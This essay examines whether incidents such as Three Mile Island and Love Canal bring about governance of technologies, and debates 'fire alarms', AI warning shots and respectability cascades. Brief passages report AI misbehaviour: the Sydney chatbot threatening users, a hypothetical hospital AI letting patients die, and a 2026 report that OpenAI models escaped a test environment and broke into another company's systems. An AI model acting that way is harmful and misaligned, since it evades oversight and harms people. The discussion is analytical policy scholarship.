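# Fire alarms and respectability cascades: do public incidents bring about the governance of emerging technologies?

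## The question and the words used for it

The governance of emerging technologies means making and enforcing rules for technologies that are still changing quickly and whose effects are not yet well known. Examples of such technologies are nuclear power in the 1950s, genetically modified crops in the 1990s and artificial intelligence (AI) now. People who worry about a new technology often expect governments and companies to do little until something goes visibly wrong, and then to act. Judging whether they are right requires looking at the history of accidents with other technologies and at how worrying about a danger becomes respectable.

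The expectation comes from a problem of timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the "Collingridge dilemma", in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design or use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution they would cause.

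Much of the difficulty of controlling a technology later is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this to the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in seeing it continue. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, describes the problem as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence its path. On that reading, there is a middle period when people know something about the impact and can still influence the path, and anything that provides that knowledge sooner is valuable.

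An incident is a specific, datable event in which a technology causes harm, nearly causes it, or visibly behaves as it should not. If one happens while the technology is young, it can alert people to the danger, and public anger may give politicians a reason to overrule the interests that have begun to form. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, calls the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents" and cites aviation, cars, nuclear energy and pipelines. Lupo's explanation is that complex technologies have weak points that engineers often find only after a failure, and that an accident can force firms to disclose designs they had kept as trade secrets.

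The evidence fits the phrase only loosely. For road safety, Lupo cites the 50,000 lives a year that Americans were losing on the roads in 1966. That toll helped lead regulators, who had been trying to prevent crashes, to also require cars in which people could survive them. But the figure is an annual total rather than a single dated event, and it need not include any one crash that changed anybody's mind.

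An incident may also come too late. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong that favours a halt to more general AI, lists timeliness among eight conditions an event must meet to bring about an effective response. It concludes that policymakers should not wait for such an event. Collingridge did not propose waiting either. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list include searching continually for errors, keeping decisions easy to reverse, keeping several technical options open, and preferring many small installations to a few very large ones. These measures make it easier to act late, so the timing of an incident matters less.

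### Fire alarms, warning shots, focusing events and near misses

Writers have several names, which they use loosely, for the kind of event they expect to bring about governance of a technology. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by the research group AI Impacts of cases from older technologies, distinguishes six terms. Four terms are enough for most purposes: "fire alarm" and "warning shot" from that list, plus "focusing event" and "near miss".

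The sense of "fire alarm" now common in writing about AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) observed that a real fire alarm is rather poor evidence of a fire, weaker than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who hesitate over the smoke walk out when the alarm rings, because the alarm creates common knowledge: everyone knows that it has rung, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. A fire alarm for a technology would be an event that creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable".

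Such an event need not hurt anyone. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, gives the example of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would count as a fire alarm only if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind.) The respectability cascade is a rival account of how a worry becomes acceptable, and it requires no such event. Each person who voices a stigmatised view makes it a little easier for someone slightly more respectable to voice it next.

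In ordinary speech, a warning shot is a shot that someone fires to miss. Some writers on catastrophic risk use the term very differently. The topic page *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, reserves it for a global catastrophe that indirectly makes a still worse one less likely by raising concern about future catastrophes. Others apply it to any incident that raises concern about a larger disaster of the same kind, and *What is a "warning shot"?*, from AISafety.info, acknowledges that some people use the term broadly. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether AI has produced no warning shots or dozens. The broad sense is more useful for studying the past, because a definition that requires a global catastrophe leaves very few cases to examine.

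Political scientists prefer "focusing event". John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 and meant several things by it: a crisis or disaster, but also a symbol that catches on, or something that happens to a policymaker personally. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997 to something a researcher could count. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) set it out in *During Disaster*, Birkland's event meets these conditions:

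- it is sudden and relatively rare;
- it does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm;
- the actual or possible harm falls on a definable place or community;
- policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until it has done so (*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, 2019). A large death toll is not enough to make something a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, argue that the COVID-19 pandemic does not fit the definition, although it had killed more than two million people by the time they published. They reason that experts had expected a pandemic, that this one unfolded over weeks and months, and that it was not confined to any one area.

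A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but wasn't. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet radar station outside Moscow, saw five intercontinental missiles on the screen. Protocol required him to report them, which might have led to a nuclear strike on the United States, but he distrusted the computer and did not. According to The Independent (2025), the warning system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. The public heard nothing of the incident at the time, so it could not then serve as a focusing event or a fire alarm. Even a public near miss is ambiguous. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an EA Forum post, points out that people can respond with alarm at how close the disaster came, or with relief that nothing happened.

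The accident at Three Mile Island fits some of these terms and not others. In 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant partly melted down and released some radioactive gas and iodine. AI Impacts classes the harm as too small to measure. The accident was an incident and also a near miss, because a melting core can do far more harm. It meets Birkland's 1997 conditions for a focusing event, although a pandemic with millions of victims does not. It qualifies only because the conditions admit events that reveal a possible future harm, and a version that required actual damage would probably exclude it. Nuclear accidents are one of the four kinds of event that Birkland studied in *After Disaster*, alongside earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills.

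Three Mile Island was a warning shot in the broad sense but falls far short of the EA Forum's definition. It is harder to say whether it was a fire alarm. American reactor safety rules were already tightening before 1979, which suggests that officials did not need an accident to make acting on the danger acceptable.

### The older "fire alarm" of political science

Scholars of American government have used "fire alarm" in a different sense since the 1980s. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts two ways Congress can monitor federal agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators routinely check what the agencies do, while in "fire-alarm" oversight they wait for somebody to complain. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes two advantages of the fire-alarm approach. Congress gets information with little effort,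 because administrative procedures let private interests report an agency that departs from what Congress wanted, and an agency that expects complaints has a reason to comply.

Kamarck (2016), in *Congressional Oversight*, uses "fire alarm" more loosely, for oversight that follows when something goes badly wrong and makes headlines. Kamarck finds that Congress favours this kind of oversight and neglects patrols, which take time and bring members little electoral reward. Oversight hearings, excluding those held by the appropriations committees, fell from 782 in the first six months of 1983 to 287 in the same months of 1997. A legislature that seldom patrols depends more on incidents to find out what is wrong.

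A legislature learns something new from the kind of alarm that McCubbins and Schwartz described. Yudkowsky's alarm may add little to what people privately suspect, but it matters because it changes what they can do without embarrassment. The older literature is still useful for the newer question because it covers in detail who raises the alarm. Cameron and Gordon describe work by Canice Prendergast on the clients of public agencies, who complain when an agency refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when it grants one by mistake. They also describe a model of appeal courts in which a dissenting judge with extreme views raises the alarm so often that the higher court stops listening. People who publicise a technology's failures also have interests, and they can lose their audience in the same way.

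### What counts as governance, and how to test a claim of cause

Collingridge wrote of the "social control" of technology; Genus and Stirling note that scholars now more often speak of its "governance". The word covers statutes, such as the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers, and the rules that agencies write under them. It also covers enforcement, including orders to shut something down, and treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rules that companies set for themselves count too, as when European supermarkets removed genetically modified food from their shelves. Public concern, parliamentary hearings and ministers' speeches may lead to governance but are not themselves governance.

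It is easy to claim that an incident brought about some piece of governance, since one need only name a disaster and a law that followed it. Four questions help to separate the stronger claims from the weaker.

1. Was action already under way? Birkland holds that focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create new policies by themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from 1975, so nobody can credit Three Mile Island with its existence. Earlier activity does not make an incident irrelevant, however. DeLeo and colleagues credit the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 with ending a long deadlock in Congress over the law that became the Oil Pollution Act.

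2. Did the incident concern the risk that the new rules address? In the mid-1990s Britain discovered that mad cow disease, which had spread through cattle feed, had reached humans. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, and AI Impacts rates its relevance to that subject as low, yet lists it among the events behind Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed nobody, appears in the same list with the same result. Blame can also miss its target in the other direction. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* raises the possibility that, after violence by a police robot, people would blame the manufacturer and the police department and pay no attention to the AI research that had made the robot possible.

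3. Was the action binding? Lupo contrasts legislation with "soft law", meaning guidelines and statements of ethical principle, which organisations can draft quickly and revise easily. A company that ignores a guideline may pay no legal penalty. Binding form is no proof of substance either: DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws enacted after disasters merely send more money to existing institutions, without any close look at whether the existing policy works.

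4. Did it last? After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and Germany decided to do the same. Japan later reopened some of its plants and returned to nuclear power as a policy; Germany finished closing its own in 2023. Birkland has generally looked for the effects of an event in the two years after it, while allowing that some take much longer to play out. Two years after Fukushima, a researcher could not yet have seen how far the two countries would diverge.

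## The argument that no fire alarm will sound

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no event will show that AGI is near and make everyone agree it is time to start working on its dangers. He was responding to the common excuse that AGI is too far away for anyone to do useful work on its dangers yet, so it makes sense to start later. Anyone who says this is in effect planning to wait for such an event.

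### Yudkowsky's premises

He starts with how people react to signs of danger when others are present. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. This produces pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately doubt that all is well but take one another's calm as evidence that it is. He cites a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students were much slower to report smoke in a room when they were in a group than when alone.

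Yudkowsky's next premise is that people misread their own hesitation. They think they are holding back because the danger is uncertain, but if that were the reason, they should hesitate more at a fire alarm than at smoke, since the alarm is weaker evidence of fire. He asks readers to imagine giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and finding this too uncertain to act on, and then to imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on the right response. If acting now feels easy, the odds were not what held them back, because the odds have not changed. This test is not conclusive, because universal agreement would be some evidence that the estimate was sound, and a reasonable person might feel more confident for that reason alone.

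An alarm works by making action socially safe, so Yudkowsky can accept that there will be plenty of evidence about AGI and still deny that there will be an alarm. He expects that people will be able to dispute each piece of evidence until AGI exists, because nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, and the first impressive feats of AI tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned a little about progress in AI, but mostly they learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky took the Go program AlphaGo more seriously, and it used more general methods, but anyone could still say that Go had turned out to be easy too.

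Yudkowsky argued that experts would not sound the alarm either. He read articles by leading researchers and extracted the conditions under which they would believe AGI was close. They would have to see how to build it with their current tools, stop finding their work difficult, and be very impressed by how clever their AI seemed, for instance in conversation. A researcher can meet the first condition only when the work is nearly finished. The second may never hold, since laboratories pay researchers to do whatever is hard at the time. Yudkowsky thought the third would mean that AGI already existed. He seems to have been wrong about that, because ChatGPT impressed a great many people in conversation from late 2022, but they did not agree that it was AGI.

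Yudkowsky argues from history that even insiders misjudge how near a breakthrough is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project are even less able to predict the timing, because it depends on what that project knows, and most people in the field know much less. They also judge how hard the problem is by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky reckoned that, with newer tools, one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years before.

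Two anecdotes show that insiders can be badly wrong, but not how often. Yudkowsky chose them because the forecasts failed, and he admits that people also said "fifty years" when the technology really was fifty years away. He claims that the forecast feels the same to the forecaster in both cases, so a listener can learn very little from the forecaster's confidence.

He had some evidence that AI researchers were in this position. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named high scores on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading pronouns. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and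 colleagues. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but for the automation of every *occupation* the figure was 121 years. Yudkowsky concluded that they were guessing. At least part of the gap may have a less damning explanation. The researchers who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, and they may have pushed their last answer later to keep it consistent with those dates.

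If no alarm is coming, waiting for one is a mistake, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be a mistake even if one came. By the time everyone agreed on what to do, enough people would be working on the problem that those who had waited could add little. Citing what he calls the "law of continued failure", he also doubts that institutions handling a danger badly will handle it well after one more warning. He suggested that people who sincerely meant to start later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best safety plan they could, then publish it despite its flaws.

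### Grace's objections

Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, tentatively accepted that people underreact to danger when others are watching. But she doubted that they need an alarm to overcome this, or that they are waiting for one.

Her first objection is that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant among unconcerned actors stayed put even though a smoke alarm was sounding. In another film, people who heard an alarm sat waiting for someone to tell them what to do. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. There is also a logical problem. If alarms sometimes fail to make leaving acceptable, someone who hears one cannot be sure that everyone else now thinks it acceptable, so common knowledge never forms.

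The films are weak evidence, since actors told to stay calm are not an ordinary crowd, and some of the people who ignore alarms have sat through too many drills. The objection also weakens the metaphor more than it weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion. If people ignore a siren designed to make them act, an ambiguous advance in AI is even less likely to do so.

Grace then gives several explanations for why alarms work when they do. In schools and dormitories, people leave because an authority requires it, and staying would get them in trouble with the university police. The people in the second film moved quickly once somebody in a vest told them to go. Leaving may also be what cooperative people are expected to do. An alarm gives nervous people a reason to leave other than their own sense that they smell smoke, and the noise is so unpleasant that even people who aren't afraid want to get away.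 Above all, Grace suspects, alarms wake people who are asleep or alert those in another part of the building. When she looked for stories of alarms saving lives, she found only cases like these, though she also recalled data suggesting that most people who die in fires are awake.

Yudkowsky could accept much of this. A student who goes outside because the dean requires it is not showing fear, so authority and norms are two ways of making it socially safe to act. But an alarm that wakes people up does not fit his account, because it works by telling them something. Likewise, if most people have not noticed a danger, an incident can help by informing them, whether or not it makes anyone less embarrassed to act.

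Grace also came to doubt the premise she had first granted, that people in a group stay put because they fear looking frightened. Many harmless acts feel as awkward as fleeing from smoke, such as wearing a cape in public, dancing before anyone else does, or correcting a professor's equation, and people who hesitate to do these things are not worried about looking frightened. They may dislike standing out in any way, or may feel that walking out alone is a bid to lead the group, which hurts if nobody follows. The group may not even be making a mistake, since people may be too jumpy when alone and company may steady them.

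Yudkowsky's argument depends little on whether people fear looking scared or fear looking odd, as long as something other than the probability of danger is holding them back. But the distinction affects the remedy, because if the cause is conformity, a single ally may be enough to get someone to act, without an event that everyone recognises.

The main disagreement is about how groups respond to danger. Grace thinks their concern normally escalates gradually. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and somebody gets up to look. Each remark shows how worried the speaker is, the others adjust, and those who are still worried find out more, until the group is either alarmed or reassured. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Grace thinks society responded in much the same way to ozone depletion and recombinant DNA (genetic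 material spliced together in the laboratory). In both cases a few scientists worried first, and she could find no single alarm. No alarm had sounded about advanced AI by 2021 either, but the median machine learning researcher in a survey she had helped run already put the chance of it leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5%.

However, people can estimate a risk at 5% and still do nothing about it. Escalation can also run in reverse. Grace describes standing with colleagues in a foreign city when they heard a loud bang nearby. They joked about bombs, the jokes met more jokes, and the subject lapsed, while Grace went on worrying and discreetly looked it up on her phone. Escalation can also be too slow. Concern about the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor and climate change did not build far enough in time. Grace concedes in a footnote that she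 is more worried about AI than average and suspects that society will agree to act too late.

Her last objection is that fire alarms have to be designed. Somebody made the detector respond to a trace of smoke with a loud noise, and somebody decided beforehand that the noise would mean people should go outside. Yudkowsky had looked for an AI development that would serve as an alarm without such preparation. Grace proposes making an alarm by choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, getting bodies with authority to agree on the precautions that each result calls for, and publishing how close AI has come to the benchmarks. A company could likewise give someone the job of a fire warden, with the power to halt a project. The people who write such rules avoid the embarrassment of looking frightened because they draft them long before an emergency.

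Grace's point changes the nature of Yudkowsky's claim, because the lack of an alarm becomes a result of choices that institutions could make differently. This is true even though building an alarm takes resources, and the institutions that would have to build this one must first take the danger seriously. It is also true even if, as Yudkowsky expected, any two people who proposed an alarm for AGI would propose different ones.

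### The dispute over warning shots

Yudkowsky's essay was about signs that AGI is near. Much of the argument since then has been about warning shots.

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened some of its users. Many people found this funny, and Microsoft treated it as a bug to patch. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024), in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, took the episode as proof that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern uses the term only for events that do no serious harm, because a shot that hits someone is no longer a warning. A sceptic can therefore always answer that nothing bad happened. Gwern concludes that people who promise to care once there is a warning shot are promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Gwern adds that early misbehaviour will come from weak systems and so look inept or even endearing, like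 a small child's threat to kill you. Gwern compares this with industrial accidents, after which investigators typically find a string of earlier faults that staff had learned to tolerate because they had led to nothing serious.

This argument is persuasive about near misses but applies less well to incidents that do real damage, which many people also call warning shots. The circularity can also be avoided. Someone who writes down beforehand which event would change their mind has a test they can fail, and Grace's built alarm is a public version of such a test.

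Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks that even a warning shot that everyone recognises would achieve little. In early 2021 he had urged people in effective altruism to treat pandemic policy as a rehearsal for AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) wrote that governments had still not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID-19, although few people had any stake in continuing it. AI companies have an enormous stake in continuing their research, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. Soares considered two reasons for hope. The first was that AI may require only modest help from governments, but he said he did not really understand this view. The second was that advisers who worry about such risks may be more senior by the time it matters. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that good advisers make much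 difference.

Readers replied that one failure proves little. Governments acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also acted before any disaster had happened when they fixed the Y2K computer bug and secured Soviet nuclear weapons through the American programme known as Nunn-Lugar. One reader who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain said it had been easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have, and that the pandemic was the best available test of whether outsiders could help them do so. That is a fair defence of his pessimism about governments solving the whole problem, but it does not support the broader claim in his post's title. A warning shot could change a good deal and still not be enough. It might lead the companies to slow down without any new law.

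By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were giving a less definite answer. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "Maybe", provided that people prepare. They expect any visible disaster to come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligent one would leave no survivors. People might therefore draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a bioweapon, the chatbot's developer could say that the model had been too stupid to see it was being tricked, and that a smarter one would fix the problem. Yet they allow that a government could use a minor disaster to stop the race to superintelligence if its officials already wanted to. They give the example of American officials who already wanted to topple the government of Iraq and used the attacks of September 2001 as their reason, though Iraq was largely unrelated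 to the attacks.

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025) that people experience an event as a warning only if they are already prepared to interpret it. She imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and decides to let thousands of intensive-care patients die. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still listening want to discuss end-of-life care. Elmore's example of a warning that worked is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She had long thought about what it would mean if a machine could converse, so when one did, she left her job and started campaigning.

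The hospital story is invented, and a person who had thought for years about language and machines is not typical. But the argument explains why the same event can transform one person's view and leave another's unchanged, which Gwern's account does not. It also gives campaigners something to do before an incident, since on Elmore's view their gains from it will be proportional to the work they have already done.

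In *Warning shots*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that governments may not need a disaster before they act on AI. He thinks people who expect them to wait for one are comparing AI with the wrong things. Politicians could wait for most disasters before acting because their own lives were not at stake. Krueger argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, who would treat the risk like the prospect of war if they understood it. His best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. He thinks the problem with AI is mostly inattention, which open letters and smaller incidents can correct.

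Much depends on that "if". One reader objected that most people's beliefs about AI are emotional and change when something visceral happens, not when someone shows them where their interests lie. The same reader added that a vivid fictional scenario might work as well as a real event. Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that fear for one's own safety can lead to a race as easily as to restraint. The governments that first understood the atomic bomb responded by building it, and the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want disarmament after the war but never agreed on its terms.

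### Which premises survive

Yudkowsky's first premise, that people hold back when others are watching, is largely accepted. His claim that they mistake embarrassment for doubt has weaker support. It relies on introspection and on a contrast between how people respond to smoke and how they respond to sirens, which is less sharp if people also ignore sirens. An alarm does make it socially safe to act, but that is probably not its main effect.

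The prediction that every sign would remain open to dispute has held up well. One answer to the LessWrong question *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* was that catching a model clearly trying to subvert security and escape would be an adequate warning. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether this was the "Three Mile Island for AI" that some security experts had been expecting. Eight days after the announcement, Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) argued that the real lesson was how self-serving hype misleads regulators.

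Yudkowsky also predicted that people would stay roughly as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end, but this prediction has held up less well. His own institute, MIRI (2024), wrote that the release of ChatGPT and other developments seemed to have shifted the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice without ridicule, "in a lot of groups". Krueger reports that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026. These changes happened without a sign that everyone accepted, as one would expect from Grace's account. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an EA Forum post, adds that AI's abilities have developed unevenly, which makes visible failures short of catastrophe more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed. Yudkowsky could still reply that the end may be near, which nobody can yet disprove.

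His advice not to wait still holds, but it no longer depends on the absence of an alarm. Elmore and Krueger both think that events can change minds, and they also advise against waiting. Grace objects only to acting *because* no alarm is coming. She thinks people should judge the evidence as it stands and allow for the likelihood that the people around them have made them too calm.

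## The argument that respectable voices open the way

Grace thinks concern builds one remark at a time, but people who remark on a taboo subject can lose their reputations. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, proposed a way past this obstacle in 2019 and called it the respectability cascade. He returned to the idea in posts from 2021 and 2023.

### Alexander's cascade and its reverse

The process starts with a view that a fair number of people hold but no respectable person will voice. The first to say it openly have so little standing that they don't mind losing it. Everyone attacks them, "but afterwards they are still basically standing", Alexander wrote in 2021, in one of two posts excerpted in *respectability cascade*, an entry in an online index to his blog. People with slightly more to lose see this and speak too. Each wave makes the next one safer, until anyone can voice the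 view with only minor stigma. Alexander thinks atheism and gay rights became acceptable in this way.

The early speakers help those who follow in two ways. They show how severe the punishment is, which onlookers may have overestimated. They also reduce it, because it is harder to shun twenty people than one.

In the other 2021 post, Alexander guessed that such a cascade had ended the conformity of 1950s America. Intellectuals had lost faith in the consensus, and a few risky attempts to speak up made that loss of faith common knowledge. The new ideas then passed from a few "mad geniuses" to artists and writers, academics, journalists, educated people generally, the wider population and finally the government. He noted that the last step was incomplete because marijuana was still illegal under federal law. Yudkowsky thought common knowledge would have to come from an alarm, but in Alexander's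 account people create it by speaking. If governments usually come last, though, a cascade could make a worry respectable years before any rules follow.

Alexander's examples are causes that succeeded, so they cannot show how often a cascade starts. He would be unlikely to include a view whose first advocates lost their jobs if those losses frightened everyone else into silence.

The process can also run backwards. *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade* (Alexander, 2023) describes a "disrespectability cascade", mostly using words as examples. In the early 1960s "Negro" was the respectable term, and Martin Luther King and Malcolm X both used it. In 1966 the activist Stokely Carmichael called for "black" instead. White supporters of civil rights adopted the new word to show their support, so anyone who kept the old one began to look like an opponent, and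 more people dropped it. By Alexander's account, hardly anyone had thought the old word offensive until Carmichael said it was, and it became offensive because people believed him. The change is stable because once well-meaning people have stopped using a word, listeners are right to suspect those who still use it.

A worry about a technology could become disreputable in the same way. If cautious scientists stop voicing it, most people who still do will be cranks, and listeners will reasonably assume that the next person to raise it is one too. A contributor to *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a discussion on LessWrong, recalled that mentioning the safety of AGI to colleagues was a faux pas even over lunch, partly because it invited the question "are you one of those LessWrong people?" Disreputable early speakers can therefore help a view or discredit it, and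 Alexander gives no rule for predicting which will happen.

### Granovetter's two crowds

Four decades earlier, the sociologist Mark Granovetter had modeled a very similar process mathematically. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them. Alexander usually gives up a disputed word when the cascade is about 70% complete, the threshold given in his title.

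Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and two rioters are enough for the person with a threshold of 2. The process continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the riot stops after the first person acts. The instigator breaks a window as before, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters and sees only one. Granovetter suggested that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals rioting in the first case and solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker in the second. Yet the two crowds differ by one person, and the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

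The general rule is short. Let *F(x)* be the share of the group with a threshold of *x* or lower, and let *r(t)* be the share acting at time *t*. Then

*r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]*

because the people who act in the next period are those for whom the present number is enough. The process stops when *r = F(r)*, since nobody who is still waiting has seen enough others act.

This sensitivity also appears when thresholds follow a bell curve rather than being evenly spaced. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and increased the spread. The final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. A poll that reports the average level of concern about a technology could therefore miss whether anyone is willing to speak second, which may matter most.

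Chance has a large effect too. Suppose a city has evenly spaced thresholds, and crowds of 100 gather in it at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of the crowds would contain no instigator, and another 14% would contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. In about half of the crowds, at most one person would riot. A crowd that rioted and one that didn't could therefore have the same grievances. By the same reasoning, two countries with nearly identical opinions about a technology could respond in opposite ways to the same accident.

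The basic model counts everyone equally, but respectable people have more influence than others. Granovetter also considered a version in which friends count for more than strangers. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 of 100 people rioting will stay out. But suppose this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and each friend counts double. The rioters now count for 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Giving the extra weight to eminent people instead of friends would bring the model close to Alexander's cascade.

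Thresholds are hard to measure before people act, so the model is hard to test. Granovetter reports one attempt by David Dozier, who studied the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their circumstances, then predicted the outcome in the other five. The model predicted far better than standard methods when the circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less than half. Even the good results may overstate the model's accuracy, because Dozier could not have measured some of the circumstances before the period he was predicting. A researcher forecasting whether a worry about a new technology will spread would need to know people's thresholds at least as well, but would have nothing like the 18 villages from which to estimate them.

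### Preference falsification and false alarms

People who are waiting for others to act may keep quiet, or they may misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran calls this misrepresentation preference falsification. He set out the idea in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and later applied it to risk with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their paper *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) gives the example of officials who publicly approve a plan to relocate residents while privately thinking it ludicrous. People also misrepresent what they know, as when an official endorses an alarming report despite having seen data that cast doubt on it.

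People who hide their doubts add to the pressure on everyone else to do the same. Some criticise others for voicing doubts they privately share. If this goes on long enough, people who never hear these doubts expressed stop having them. But as long as the doubts remain, a small shock can bring them into the open, and public opinion then appears to change suddenly. Kuran had earlier used this idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise.

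An availability cascade combines this pressure with honest error. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The more people talk about a risk, the more easily examples come to mind, so the risk seems more likely and people talk about it more. Some people come to believe that a waste dump is dangerous because their neighbours seem to believe it, while others only say so to stay in good standing. In Kuran and Sunstein's example, Barr believes the claim because Ames does, and Cotton takes it seriously because both of them do. By the time Entin learns that all his friends agree, their agreement may rest on what Ames thought.

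The argument's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a disused canal. A chemical company had filled the canal with more than 21,000 tons of waste and then sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. The canal overflowed in 1976. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, and early in 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that the contamination was not threatening. That summer Lois Gibbs, a resident alarmed by newspaper stories, began going door to door. She became president of the homeowners' association and worked to keep the story in the news, for instance by planning to take two coffins to the state capitol. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and within days President Carter did too.

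Anyone who questioned the danger now risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 someone leaked a study that found chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. That May, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

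Other scientists later discredited the chromosome study, and the state health department's follow-up research found no abnormal health trends among residents. Kuran and Sunstein concluded in 1999 that nobody had proved the site ever posed a significant risk. If they are right, public alarm brought about a binding and lasting law in response to a danger that may not have existed. The EPA had been working on a draft of the law before the publicity of 1978, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage.

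Love Canal was not much of a fire alarm either. The overflow came two years before the emergency and did not by itself make people act. Newspapers, a determined campaigner and neighbours comparing the air readings from their homes turned it into a national crisis.

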